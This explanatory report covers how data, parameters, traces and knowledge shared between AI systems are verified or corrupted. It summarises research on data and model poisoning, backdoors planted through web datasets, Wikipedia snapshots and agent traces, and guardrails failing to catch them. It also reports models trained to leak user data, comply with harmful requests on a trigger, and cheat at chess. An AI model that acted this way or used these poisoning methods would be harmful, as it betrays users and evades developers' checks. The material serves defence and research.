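# Verifying the data, parameters and knowledge that AI systems share

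## What do collaborating AI systems share, and how is it corrupted?

Most AI systems in use today are machine-learning models, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the program does its task well. A developer can train a model alone on its own data, but AI systems increasingly learn from one another. Phones can help train a shared keyboard model, and hospitals can train a diagnostic model together without exchanging patient records. Software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, read notes that other agents left in a shared store.

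An update is anything a system accepts from another that changes its knowledge or behavior: training data, parameters, answers to learn from, documents, memories or skills. Verifying an update means finding out whether it arrived unchanged, who made it, whether it is current, and whether what the system would learn from it is correct. A system can confirm the first three and still learn something false.

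In *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024) imagine many agents, each on its own device and learning new tasks for as long as it runs, with no central server to schedule what they exchange. An agent could broadcast a discovery to all the others, or ask them what they know when it meets an unfamiliar task. A robot that has had a serious accident could share its record of the accident so that no other robot repeats the mistake. A computer that has found a defence against a new kind of network attack could send that defence to every other machine.

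All this depends on an assumption that Soltoggio and colleagues state: agents share knowledge to help, and do not try to deceive or undermine one another. They drop this assumption when they discuss risks, because knowledge from another agent may be wrong or deliberately deceptive. Information of any kind has always had this problem, but it could do more harm here because the exchange is fast and automatic. Agents could therefore deal only with a close group of trusted partners. Soltoggio and colleagues think it would be better for agents to test what they receive before using it, and check that it fits their own objectives.

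Soltoggio and colleagues seem right to prefer testing to a closed group. A closed group keeps strangers out, but it also loses what they know, and a trusted member can still be mistaken or have its machine taken over by an intruder. However, the researchers do not specify a test, and it is not obvious how to test a file of ten million numbers. They also count decentralisation as a protection, since many independent agents with different goals should fail less catastrophically than one central model. That holds only while the agents fail separately. A broadcast can spread a flawed defence to every machine as fast as a good one, and the researchers warn that knowledge is hard to remove once it has spread through a collective.

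### What systems send one another

The more an agent learns from its data before sharing, the less it has to transmit, because a small set of parameters can hold what a model has learned from a very large dataset. Parameters are also more private than raw data, which expose whatever they contain. However, almost any recipient can use raw data, while parameters generally work only in a model built the same way.

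Several other forms fall between these. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that show how a small change to that parameter would raise or lower the model's error. An adapter is a small set of parameters added to a large model to change how it behaves. Agents that run the same large model can exchange only their adapters. A model can also learn from another model's answers. In retrieval, an agent looks up a document or a stored memory and reads it while it works, without any training.

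| What one system sends | Size | What it can expose | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw training data | Large, above all for images | The records themselves | Yes, item by item |
| Gradients | One number per parameter | Traces of the data behind them | No |
| Whole parameters | One number per parameter, often far less than the data | Some of the training data, to a skilled attacker | No |
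| Adapters | A small fraction of the model | Traces of the data used to train them | No |
| Generated answers | Small singly, large as a training set | Whatever the answering model repeats | Yes |
| Documents, memories, skills | Usually small | Whatever the writer put in | Yes, though skills may contain code |

Sharing gradients and parameters keeps training data only partly private. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gives the simple example of a text model that only records which words occur, where the non-zero entries in a user's gradient show exactly which words that user typed. Attacks on the sum of many gradients from a larger network are harder but still possible.

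Sharing parameters instead of data helps protect privacy but makes mistakes harder to see. A reviewer who opens a folder of labelled photographs can see that someone has labelled a car as a bird. If a participant trains on that photograph and sends only the resulting parameters, the mistake becomes a slight shift spread over many numbers. Even when shared items are readable, there are usually far too many for anyone to read.

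### One round of federated learning

Federated learning is the best-studied way for systems to learn together, and most of the vocabulary of corrupted updates comes from it. McMahan and colleagues, then at Google, proposed it for phones, whose owners type and photograph things that they would not want to upload. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends each of them the current parameters, $w_t$.
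2. Each chosen participant $k$ trains the model on its own data, in one or more passes, and arrives at new parameters, $w_{t+1}^{k}$.
3. The participant sends the new parameters back. Its data stay where they are.
4. The server averages what it receives and starts the next round from the result.

The average gives more weight to participants with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

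Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples that participant $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total for everyone in the round. Because the weights $n_k/n$ add up to one, the server gets the same result by averaging the changes and adding them to the old parameters:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\left(w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t\right)$$

There is no general reason to expect that averaging the parameters of two trained networks will produce a network that works. McMahan and colleagues tried it with two networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did markedly better on the full set of training images than either network alone. In federated learning, every participant starts each round from the server's model, so averaging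 should work.

The formula does not limit how far a bad contribution can move the average. Suppose three participants hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, so their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If each finds that a parameter should rise by 0.1, the average change is 0.1. If the participant with 100 examples instead reports −20, the average becomes −2 + 0.03 + 0.06 = −1.91, so the parameter falls even though participants with 90% of the data found that it should rise. The server also cannot directly check the number of examples that a participant reports, because it cannot see the data.

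McMahan and colleagues knew that some participants would send corrupted updates but left the problem outside their study. Ten years later, the survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still describes plain averaging as vulnerable to deceitful updates, outliers and uneven data. Rules that limit the influence of a bad minority are called robust aggregation.

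Some of the original design's privacy features also make verification harder. The server can average updates without knowing who sent them, so McMahan and colleagues suggested that participants could send them anonymously, for instance through the Tor network. They also recommended that the server delete each update after applying it. Both are sensible ways to protect users, but they prevent anyone from holding a sender accountable or examining past updates when the model later goes wrong.

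### Where corruption gets in

Corruption can enter at the data source, through the sender, on the channel, in storage for data or parameters, or on the machine that does the computing.

Corruption can begin at the source, when an attacker changes the data that honest participants learn from. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary who controls part of the training set inserts or modifies training examples. The first known cases, from 2006 and 2008, involved software that learned to recognise computer worms and spam. The crude method is to swap the examples' labels. In subtler attacks, which Raj P V and colleagues call clean-label poisoning, the attacker leaves every label correct but alters the examples too slightly for a person to notice, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack.

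A dishonest sender doesn't need bad data, because it can skip the training and write whatever parameters it likes. NIST calls this model poisoning. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a wide-ranging survey, this is potentially powerful because the attacker can build an update for the exact effect it wants. The attacker can also see the current model, since the server sends it to every participant. A method that stopped well-informed attackers from poisoning updates would necessarily stop poisoned data too.

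How much harm one sender can do depends on how many others take part. One bad phone among a very large number may be insignificant, but one bad member of a small consortium of organisations could have an enormous effect, and it can take part in every round. An attacker can also gain influence by posing as many participants at once, which is known as a Sybil attack.

Outsiders may intercept messages on the channel between sender and recipient and, if the messages are unprotected, alter them. Data that were clean when they arrived may also be altered in the store. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with American, Australian, New Zealand and British partners, names insiders and network intruders as people who might alter stored data.

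Agents often store information in a shared memory, where one agent's notes become another's evidence. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) list memory poisoning as one of nine categories of risk in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. This category includes planted content that lies dormant in a shared database. They compiled their list of 193 threats by prompting a generative model for possible attacks and having an expert review the results. The list does not measure how often these attacks occur.

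Whoever controls the server that averages the participants' parameters can also ignore them and substitute others. McMahan and colleagues accepted that participants have to place some trust in the server. An attacker can also corrupt a model through its software. NIST lists third-party code libraries among the things an attacker might modify, and a modified library can produce a bad model even if every participant is honest and every dataset is clean.

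### Error, sabotage and backdoors

Corruption often happens without an attacker. The code that prepares the data has a bug, someone labels examples carelessly, or a device drops out halfway. The NSA notes that data from third parties may be inaccurate by accident or by design. Either way, the inaccuracy can pass into models trained on the data, and then into models that developers build from those.

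The motive behind a bad update matters a great deal to whoever designs the check, even though it makes no difference to a recipient who only wants to know whether the update is accurate. A faulty sensor keeps producing the same kind of fault after an engineer installs a filter for it, but an attacker may study the filter and send something that passes. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* distinguishes attackers who must fix their plan at the start from those who can adapt it during training. A filter that works well against noise or a fixed attack may do poorly against an adaptive attacker.

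Some attackers want the model to perform badly in general. Others want to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. In an image recognition example from the same survey, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and gets the model to learn that these are birds, so the model associates the mark with birds. Later, the attacker can add the mark to any picture of a green car, and the model will classify it as a bird.

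Ordinary tests reveal general damage to a model but not a backdoor, because the test pictures lack the mark that triggers it and the model handles them correctly. In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is a natural feature of the picture instead of an artificial mark. If the model learns to misclassify all green cars, for example, the attacker doesn't have to alter any pictures after training. These errors do affect test results, but if one test picture in a thousand shows a green car, getting all of them wrong lowers accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

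The two aims overlap. An attack that ruins a model for everyone except a small group of participants is general damage to most of them, but resembles a backdoor to that group. The distinction still helps explain why a high score on a standard test is weak evidence that a model has no planted behaviour. To find a backdoor by testing, the tester has to try the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

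### Hashes, signatures and the four properties

With two standard tools, a recipient can answer most of the questions about an update that have exact answers. One is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if any bit of the file changes. The publisher of a dataset or parameter file publishes its hash, and the recipient computes the hash of the copy that arrived. If the two match, the copy is the same as the original. NSA recommends this method for data in storage and in transit. The recipient must already have the right hash, however, and an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash printed beside it.

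A digital signature closes that gap. The publisher computes the signature from the file and a secret number, the private key, so nobody without the key can produce it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this file and that nobody has altered it since. In NSA's scheme, the original dataset carries a signature, and everyone who revises it signs the revision, so the record shows who changed what.

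Signatures fail if someone steals the key. *Security* sets out the design principles of The Update Framework, a system for distributing software safely. The system is designed to limit the damage from such theft by requiring several keys to sign and making stolen keys quick to replace.

An obsolete file can also have a valid signature. In a rollback attack, the attacker sends an old version with a flaw that the publisher has since fixed. The signature is still valid because the publisher did sign that version. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending files that the recipient already has, so the recipient never learns of newer ones. Under The Update Framework, a recipient should never accept a file older than one it has already seen, and should notice when there may be new versions that it cannot obtain.

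These tools cover three properties. Integrity means that an item has not changed since a given moment. (NIST also uses the word for a model's correct behaviour.) Authenticity means that the item comes from the party named as its source. Freshness means that it is the current version, not an old one sent again. Hashes and signatures cannot provide a fourth property, content trust, which is justified confidence that what the item says or teaches is true and harmless.

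A bus timetable can have integrity, authenticity and freshness and still be wrong. Suppose a passenger downloads one from the bus company. The file is exactly the one the company published, the company's signature is valid, and no later edition exists. But a clerk typed 23:40 for the last bus, which leaves at 22:40, so a passenger who relies on the timetable will miss it.

*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the web standard for signed digital credentials such as licences and diplomas, defines verification as a check that a credential is an authentic and current statement of its issuer. It states that verification does not imply that the claims in the credential are true. The recipient has to judge those claims by its own rules, which the standard does not specify.

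A server in federated learning has difficulty checking the parameter changes it receives. A hospital may compute a change in good faith from wrongly labelled scans, then sign it and send it promptly, and the change may arrive intact. The server cannot look at the scans, and the mistake is not obvious from the numbers it receives.

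## Can data sources be checked before training?

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting the next piece of text. Developers first train it on more text than anyone could read, mostly from the public web, in a stage called pretraining, so they need to know how much bad text it takes to do harm.

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker has to control 0.1% of that data, large models should be safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to write more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that it failed for one simple attack. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, the words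 and word fragments that a language model reads. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They ran each set-up three times, for 72 models in all.

The researchers planted a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. To test a model, they gave it 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity rises as text becomes harder to predict, and an increase of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

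The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. As a share of the smallest and largest training sets, that is

$$\frac{420{,}000}{6 \times 10^{9}} = 0.007\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The share fell by a factor of more than 40, and the attack still worked.

Gibberish is one of the easier behaviours to plant and is easy to measure. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, notes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data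 Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison varies with its size and how far its training has progressed. The figure of 250 is therefore best read as a result for one backdoor, and other attacks may need more or fewer documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a more harmful behaviour in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed the request. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

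An attacker still has to get the documents into somebody's training set. Anthropic thinks this is the main obstacle for attackers, more than the number of documents needed.

### Web datasets that change after publication

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, has about 400 million, each with a caption, and anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original sites. This saves the maintainers storage costs and some legal trouble, but someone who downloads the images a year later may get different ones from those the maintainers saw.

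Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could change the images in a dataset by taking over expired domains. Site owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and serve new images from the old addresses. In 2022, 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M were on expired domains, as were 6.48% of those in PubFig, an older dataset of faces. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M.

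Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests that arrived, without sending any pictures back. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the picture they had targeted in 60% of cases. They also looked for evidence of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

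Publishing a hash for each item blocks this attack. The maintainer lists each picture's original hash beside its address, and the downloading program discards any picture whose hash does not match. A new owner of the domain can then remove pictures from the dataset but cannot replace them.

However, a hash also changes when a site recompresses or crops its images. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, although the researchers had found no sign of poisoning in the dataset. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes slightly, would keep more of them. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so this check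 gives little protection.

By May 2024, when the paper was revised, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, had published hashes of their images. Carlini and colleagues had also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. Published hashes help only if someone checks them. PubFig and another face dataset, FaceScrub, had listed hashes for years, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them.

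Hashes do not help if the content was already bad when it was collected. Wikipedia forbids automated programs from copying its live site and instead publishes snapshots, which many developers use for training. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when the snapshot program reached it. The program copied articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They estimated that an attacker who timed edits this way could get them into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles, although Wikipedia's limits on editing would lower this figure in practice. Most of the other language editions they examined were easier to poison than the English one.

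Wikipedia could make its snapshots harder to poison by copying articles in random order, or by holding a snapshot back and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. According to Carlini and colleagues, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors undo from 50% to 90%. An edit that looks correct to a human editor would still get through.

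### Provenance records, allowlists and filters

A hash or signature protects a dataset only after someone computes it. To trace what happened earlier, a developer needs a provenance record, which lists where each item came from, who collected it and when, and what has been done to it since. The signed revisions that NSA recommends are one way to guard such a record against tampering. The record is most useful when a source turns out to be bad, because the developer can then find every item that came from it. But even a signed record can be wrong if the collector was careless or deceived.

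A developer can also accept data only from sources on an allowlist. This works well for a hospital that knows its five partner hospitals. It is much weaker on the open web, because a list of trusted domain names will still include a name after a stranger has bought it. Nearly any allowlist for text would also include Wikipedia, which the public can edit. Carlini and colleagues describe decisions about which domains to trust as ad hoc at best, and suggest that a developer might instead accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many separate sites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the developer would lose every pair that appears on only one.

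Allowlists and provenance records also tend to treat a website as a single source, although strangers write part of many pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how often a planted reader comment would end up in training data. They posted nothing on live sites. Instead, they replaced existing comments in saved copies of web pages and ran the pages through the steps that developers use to prepare text:

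- Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section.
- Of the planted comments, 71.9% were still there after a program had extracted the plain text from the page.
- Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed simple rules on matters such as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed a test for English, and 47.1% of the rest passed a test of writing quality. Together, the filters let through 5.5%.

Multiplying the three stages gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

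$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

That is 0.13%, or about one page in 750. The filters removed most pages, but for reasons unrelated to the attack. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. The filters measure quality, and a planted comment can be well written.

At this rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in a training set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. However, 250 comments may not plant the same backdoor as the documents in the 250-document study, because the comments averaged fewer than 40 words and the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues also counted every page with a comment section as open to attack, although moderators or login requirements would stop some posts. Advertisements, which also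 let strangers put text on a page, did not pose this risk because their content does not appear in the extracted text.

Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text with small amounts of planted opinion, such as a preference for one carmaker over its rival. The models picked up the preference, but later training on clean conversations weakened it, more so in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. But a backdoor may fade less easily than a mild preference, because ordinary training examples often relate to the preference and never contain the trigger.

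Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. A faithful rewrite preserves the text's claims, including false ones. In the same study, rewriting removed gibberish of the kind Souly and colleagues planted, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived.

### Agents that learn from other agents' records

Developers of AI agents often train them on traces, step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. A strong "teacher" agent carries out thousands of tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a cheaper "student" on the traces. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied how an attacker could plant a backdoor in the student. In their experiments, the backdoor made the agent send a user's private information to the attacker's server whenever a trigger appeared in what it was reading. They used two standard sets of test tasks: τ-Bench, where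 the agent serves customers using software tools, and WebArena, where it navigates websites.

They examined three points of entry:

- **The traces.** The attacker poses as a data supplier and includes traces in which an agent sees the trigger and leaks the data.
- **The base model.** The attacker publishes a model that already contains the backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean traces.
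- **The environment.** The attacker never touches the dataset, but plants instructions in a web page or a tool's output. The teacher reads them while the developer is recording, obeys, and so produces a bad trace.

When the attacker supplied traces directly, a small number was again enough, and the success rate rose sharply once that number was reached. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned traces had no effect and 80 produced a leak in about 1% of tasks, but 100, or 2.5% of the training set, produced one in 97%. On WebArena, the smallest number of poisoned samples that had any effect was 225, and 454, or 1%, were enough for a success rate of 99%. Larger student models were no safer, since 200 poisoned traces led to a successful attack in 47% of tasks for a model with 3 billion parameters and in more than 99% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

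The attack through the base model shows that a developer needs to check more than its own data. The backdoor still worked in more than 90% of τ-Bench tasks and in all WebArena tasks after the model was fine-tuned on thousands of clean examples. A developer can separately confirm that a downloaded model is the one its maker published, but that wouldn't help if the maker was the attacker.

Poisoning the environment is specific to agents, and it is probably the hardest of these attacks for a developer to notice, because the developer's own trusted teacher model writes the bad traces. Boisvert and colleagues used it to produce 200 poisoned traces on τ-Bench (5% of the dataset) and 1,242 poisoned samples on WebArena (2.3%). The WebArena samples had also passed two rounds of review by other models that judged whether the traces made sense. Fine-tuning raised the share of tasks in which the student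 model obeyed the planted instructions from 17% to 100% on τ-Bench and from 41% to about 92% on WebArena. Ordinary prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions hidden in what it reads, therefore does not fully explain the student's behavior.

Ordinary performance tests did not reveal the poisoning. The student completed 23% of τ-Bench tasks before training on the poisoned dataset and 44% after, because most of the traces were good and the student learned from them.

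Boisvert and colleagues then tried to filter the traces with four guardrail models, which other developers had trained to flag unsafe content. Each cell gives the share of poisoned traces the guardrail flagged, then the share of clean traces it flagged by mistake.

| Guardrail model | Supplied traces, WebArena | Supplied traces, τ-Bench | Poisoned environment, WebArena | Poisoned environment, τ-Bench |
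|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

Most of these results are no better than chance. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean τ-Bench traces because customers normally give their addresses and card numbers in these tasks. In one setting, AprielGuard would have removed more than two-thirds of the poisoned samples without removing any clean ones. Boisvert and colleagues note that several hundred poisoned samples would remain, more than the 225 that had some effect in their earlier test. They inferred this from the counts and did not train a student on the filtered data. The thresholds are steep, so the filter might weaken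 the attack more than Boisvert and colleagues suggest.

The guardrails have difficulty because agents send data to servers all the time, and doing so is wrong here only because the user never asked for it. A filter has to compare the action with the user's goal and with everything the agent did before. Even that is unreliable. When the researchers used GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to judge a running agent's actions in context, it caught every attack on WebArena without a false alarm, but on τ-Bench it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless cases.

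### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All of these filters look for something wrong in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues described a case in which there was nothing for a reader to find. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models and set out its steps:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats.
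2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats far more often than it did before. A person who inspected the training data would see only numbers.

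In the original experiments, this transfer worked only when teacher and student came from the same base model, the pretrained model from which developers make more specialised ones. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a preference for owls did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. A plausible reason is that the teacher's instruction slightly shifts its choice of numbers, and a student with nearly the same parameters can most easily imitate those choices by shifting in the same way, which also changes its answers about animals. The numbers would then contain no message about owls that other models could decode. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this kind of explanation. In one of its experiments, a single direction in the model's internal activity accounted for the transfer.

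Ordinary prose can carry a trait too. In *You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* (2026), a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased texts, and strict filters removed any paraphrase unfaithful to the original. Student models trained on the remaining paraphrases still acquired the preference. A preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the texts had nothing to do with the animal, and by 18 points when their content contradicted the preference. The meaning of the text seemed to make little difference, so filters that check meaning may not catch the trait.

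Dubiński and colleagues also tried to pass on traits more serious than a preference for dolphins. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then had it write number sequences without any names or French. A student trained on these sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game that it could not win honestly. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the same model without that training. Skills can pass on in the same way. When a student learned from a teacher's answers to unrelated questions, its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%, compared with 95% for the teacher.

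This seems unlikely to happen often by accident. Nief and colleagues found the effect when they trained the student through LoRA, a common kind of adapter, but not when they adjusted all of the student's parameters. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 13% when the prompt was blank. Without the training, the rate was 9%.

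The later results do not remove this doubt, because Dubiński and colleagues also trained their students through LoRA. In the French and chess experiments, the students learned from text and from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step. A company has these probabilities when it trains one of its own models on another, but an ordinary dataset does not contain them. The letter-counting student learned from text alone, so the probabilities are not always necessary.

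Using different base models also does not guarantee that traits won't transfer. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that a trait passed between different base models and survived all the data-level defences they tested.

For text that a model wrote, the most useful thing to check may be which model wrote it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where generated data came from and testing the model that produced them for unwanted traits. A provenance record that names the generating model and its base lets a developer examine one model instead of millions of innocent-looking lines, though the examination may still miss a backdoor.

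### What official guidance and law require

The joint guidance that NSA and its partners published on 22 May 2025 covers three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, in which the data a system receives gradually come to differ from the data it was trained on. According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, the first of the guidance's ten steps is to make sure that data come from trusted, reliable and accurate sources, and the second is to keep the data intact. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency's announcement, encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance, which is voluntary.

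The European Union's AI Act is binding, and Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select staff, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks that manipulate the training data. They must do the same for attacks on pretrained components, which the Act calls model poisoning, although NIST uses that term for dishonest updates. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also reduce the risk that the system's biased outputs will distort its later inputs.

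These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. Article 15 sets no minimum detection rate, so a provider that relies on a content filter will have to justify that choice itself.

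## Are these the parameters their maker published?

Many developers build on someone else's model by downloading its parameters from a model hub, a website where people publish models. They need to know whether the files are the ones the model's maker published, and they can check this exactly. The parameters can also change later, while they sit in a computer's memory, where they are harder to check. Other users never receive the parameters, because another company runs the model and sends back only its answers. These users may have only statistical evidence about whether the parameters are the published ones.

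### Signing a model file by file

A language model usually comes as several files. One or more hold the parameters, another describes the structure of the network, and another tells the program how to split text into tokens. A publisher could sign each file separately, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could then combine signed files that do not belong together. OpenSSF Model Signing, a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers all the files with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the parts of the format, which publisher and recipient use as follows:

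1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. The recipient's program checks that the signature is valid and that it comes from the expected publisher.
5. It computes the hashes of the files that arrived and compares them with the manifest.

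Suppose a model has three files, and one of its parameters is 0.5. The publisher stores each parameter in 16 bits: one for the sign $s$, five for the exponent $e$ and ten for the fraction $f$. For ordinary values, the number is

$$(-1)^{s} \times 2^{\,e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{1024}\right)$$

For 0.5, the exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary. An attacker changes its first bit, which makes it 11110, or 30. The parameter is now $2^{15} = 32{,}768$, and every other bit in the file is as it was. The recipient's program compares the hashes (invented here, and much shorter than real ones):

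| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the file that arrived |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 51e0 | 51e0 |
| tokenizer.json | c7a4 | c7a4 |
| model.safetensors | 9b3f | 20d8 |

The last pair differs, so verification fails. The attacker could write the new hash into the manifest, but then the publisher's signature would no longer match the manifest. The attacker could also sign the new manifest with another key, which would produce a valid signature under the wrong name.

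A valid signature means little unless the recipient knows whose signature to expect, because anyone can sign anyone else's model. In a Red Hat demonstration, a user downloads one of IBM's Granite models, signs it under their own identity and verifies it successfully. The user then deletes the configuration file, and verification fails.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends checking a model right after download and again just before loading it. Having a separate hash for each file makes these checks faster, because a computer can check several files at once and a recipient can skip files it will not use.

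### Short-lived keys and a public log

A publisher that signs with the same private key for years has to protect that key the whole time. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids this with keys that are useful only briefly. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the program that trains the model first proves its identity, or its developer's, through an existing login system. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties the signing key to that identity and expires soon after the program has had time to sign one model. The program signs the model, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log.

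The publisher uploads the certificate and proof that the log contains the entry with the model, so recipients can still verify the signature after the certificate has expired. The log also helps a company notice if a rogue employee has signed a model in its name. It doesn't prevent this, so someone at the company has to watch it.

### Who signs models

The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes models in an online catalogue called NGC. It has signed all its own models there since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users can check the signatures with NVIDIA's public certificate and free software.

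OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype of automatic signing on Kaggle, Google's hub, in which authors upload models as usual and the hub signs each one with the identity of the uploader's account. This is convenient, but it gives the hub more power. CoSAI argues that signing completely removes the risk that a malicious hub will alter a model, which is true if the author signs before uploading and the recipient checks the signature. If the hub signs for its users, an intruder who took it over could sign altered models in their names.

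Nobody appears to have measured and published what share of the models on Hugging Face, the best-known hub, are signed. Program code offers a rough comparison, though signing has been possible there for much longer. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion commits, the recorded changes that programmers make to their code, and found that 17.59% were signed and that only 0.02% of the signed commits used the family of signatures that includes Sigstore's. Programmers can sign every commit automatically, so the share for models could well be lower.

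### What a valid signature leaves open

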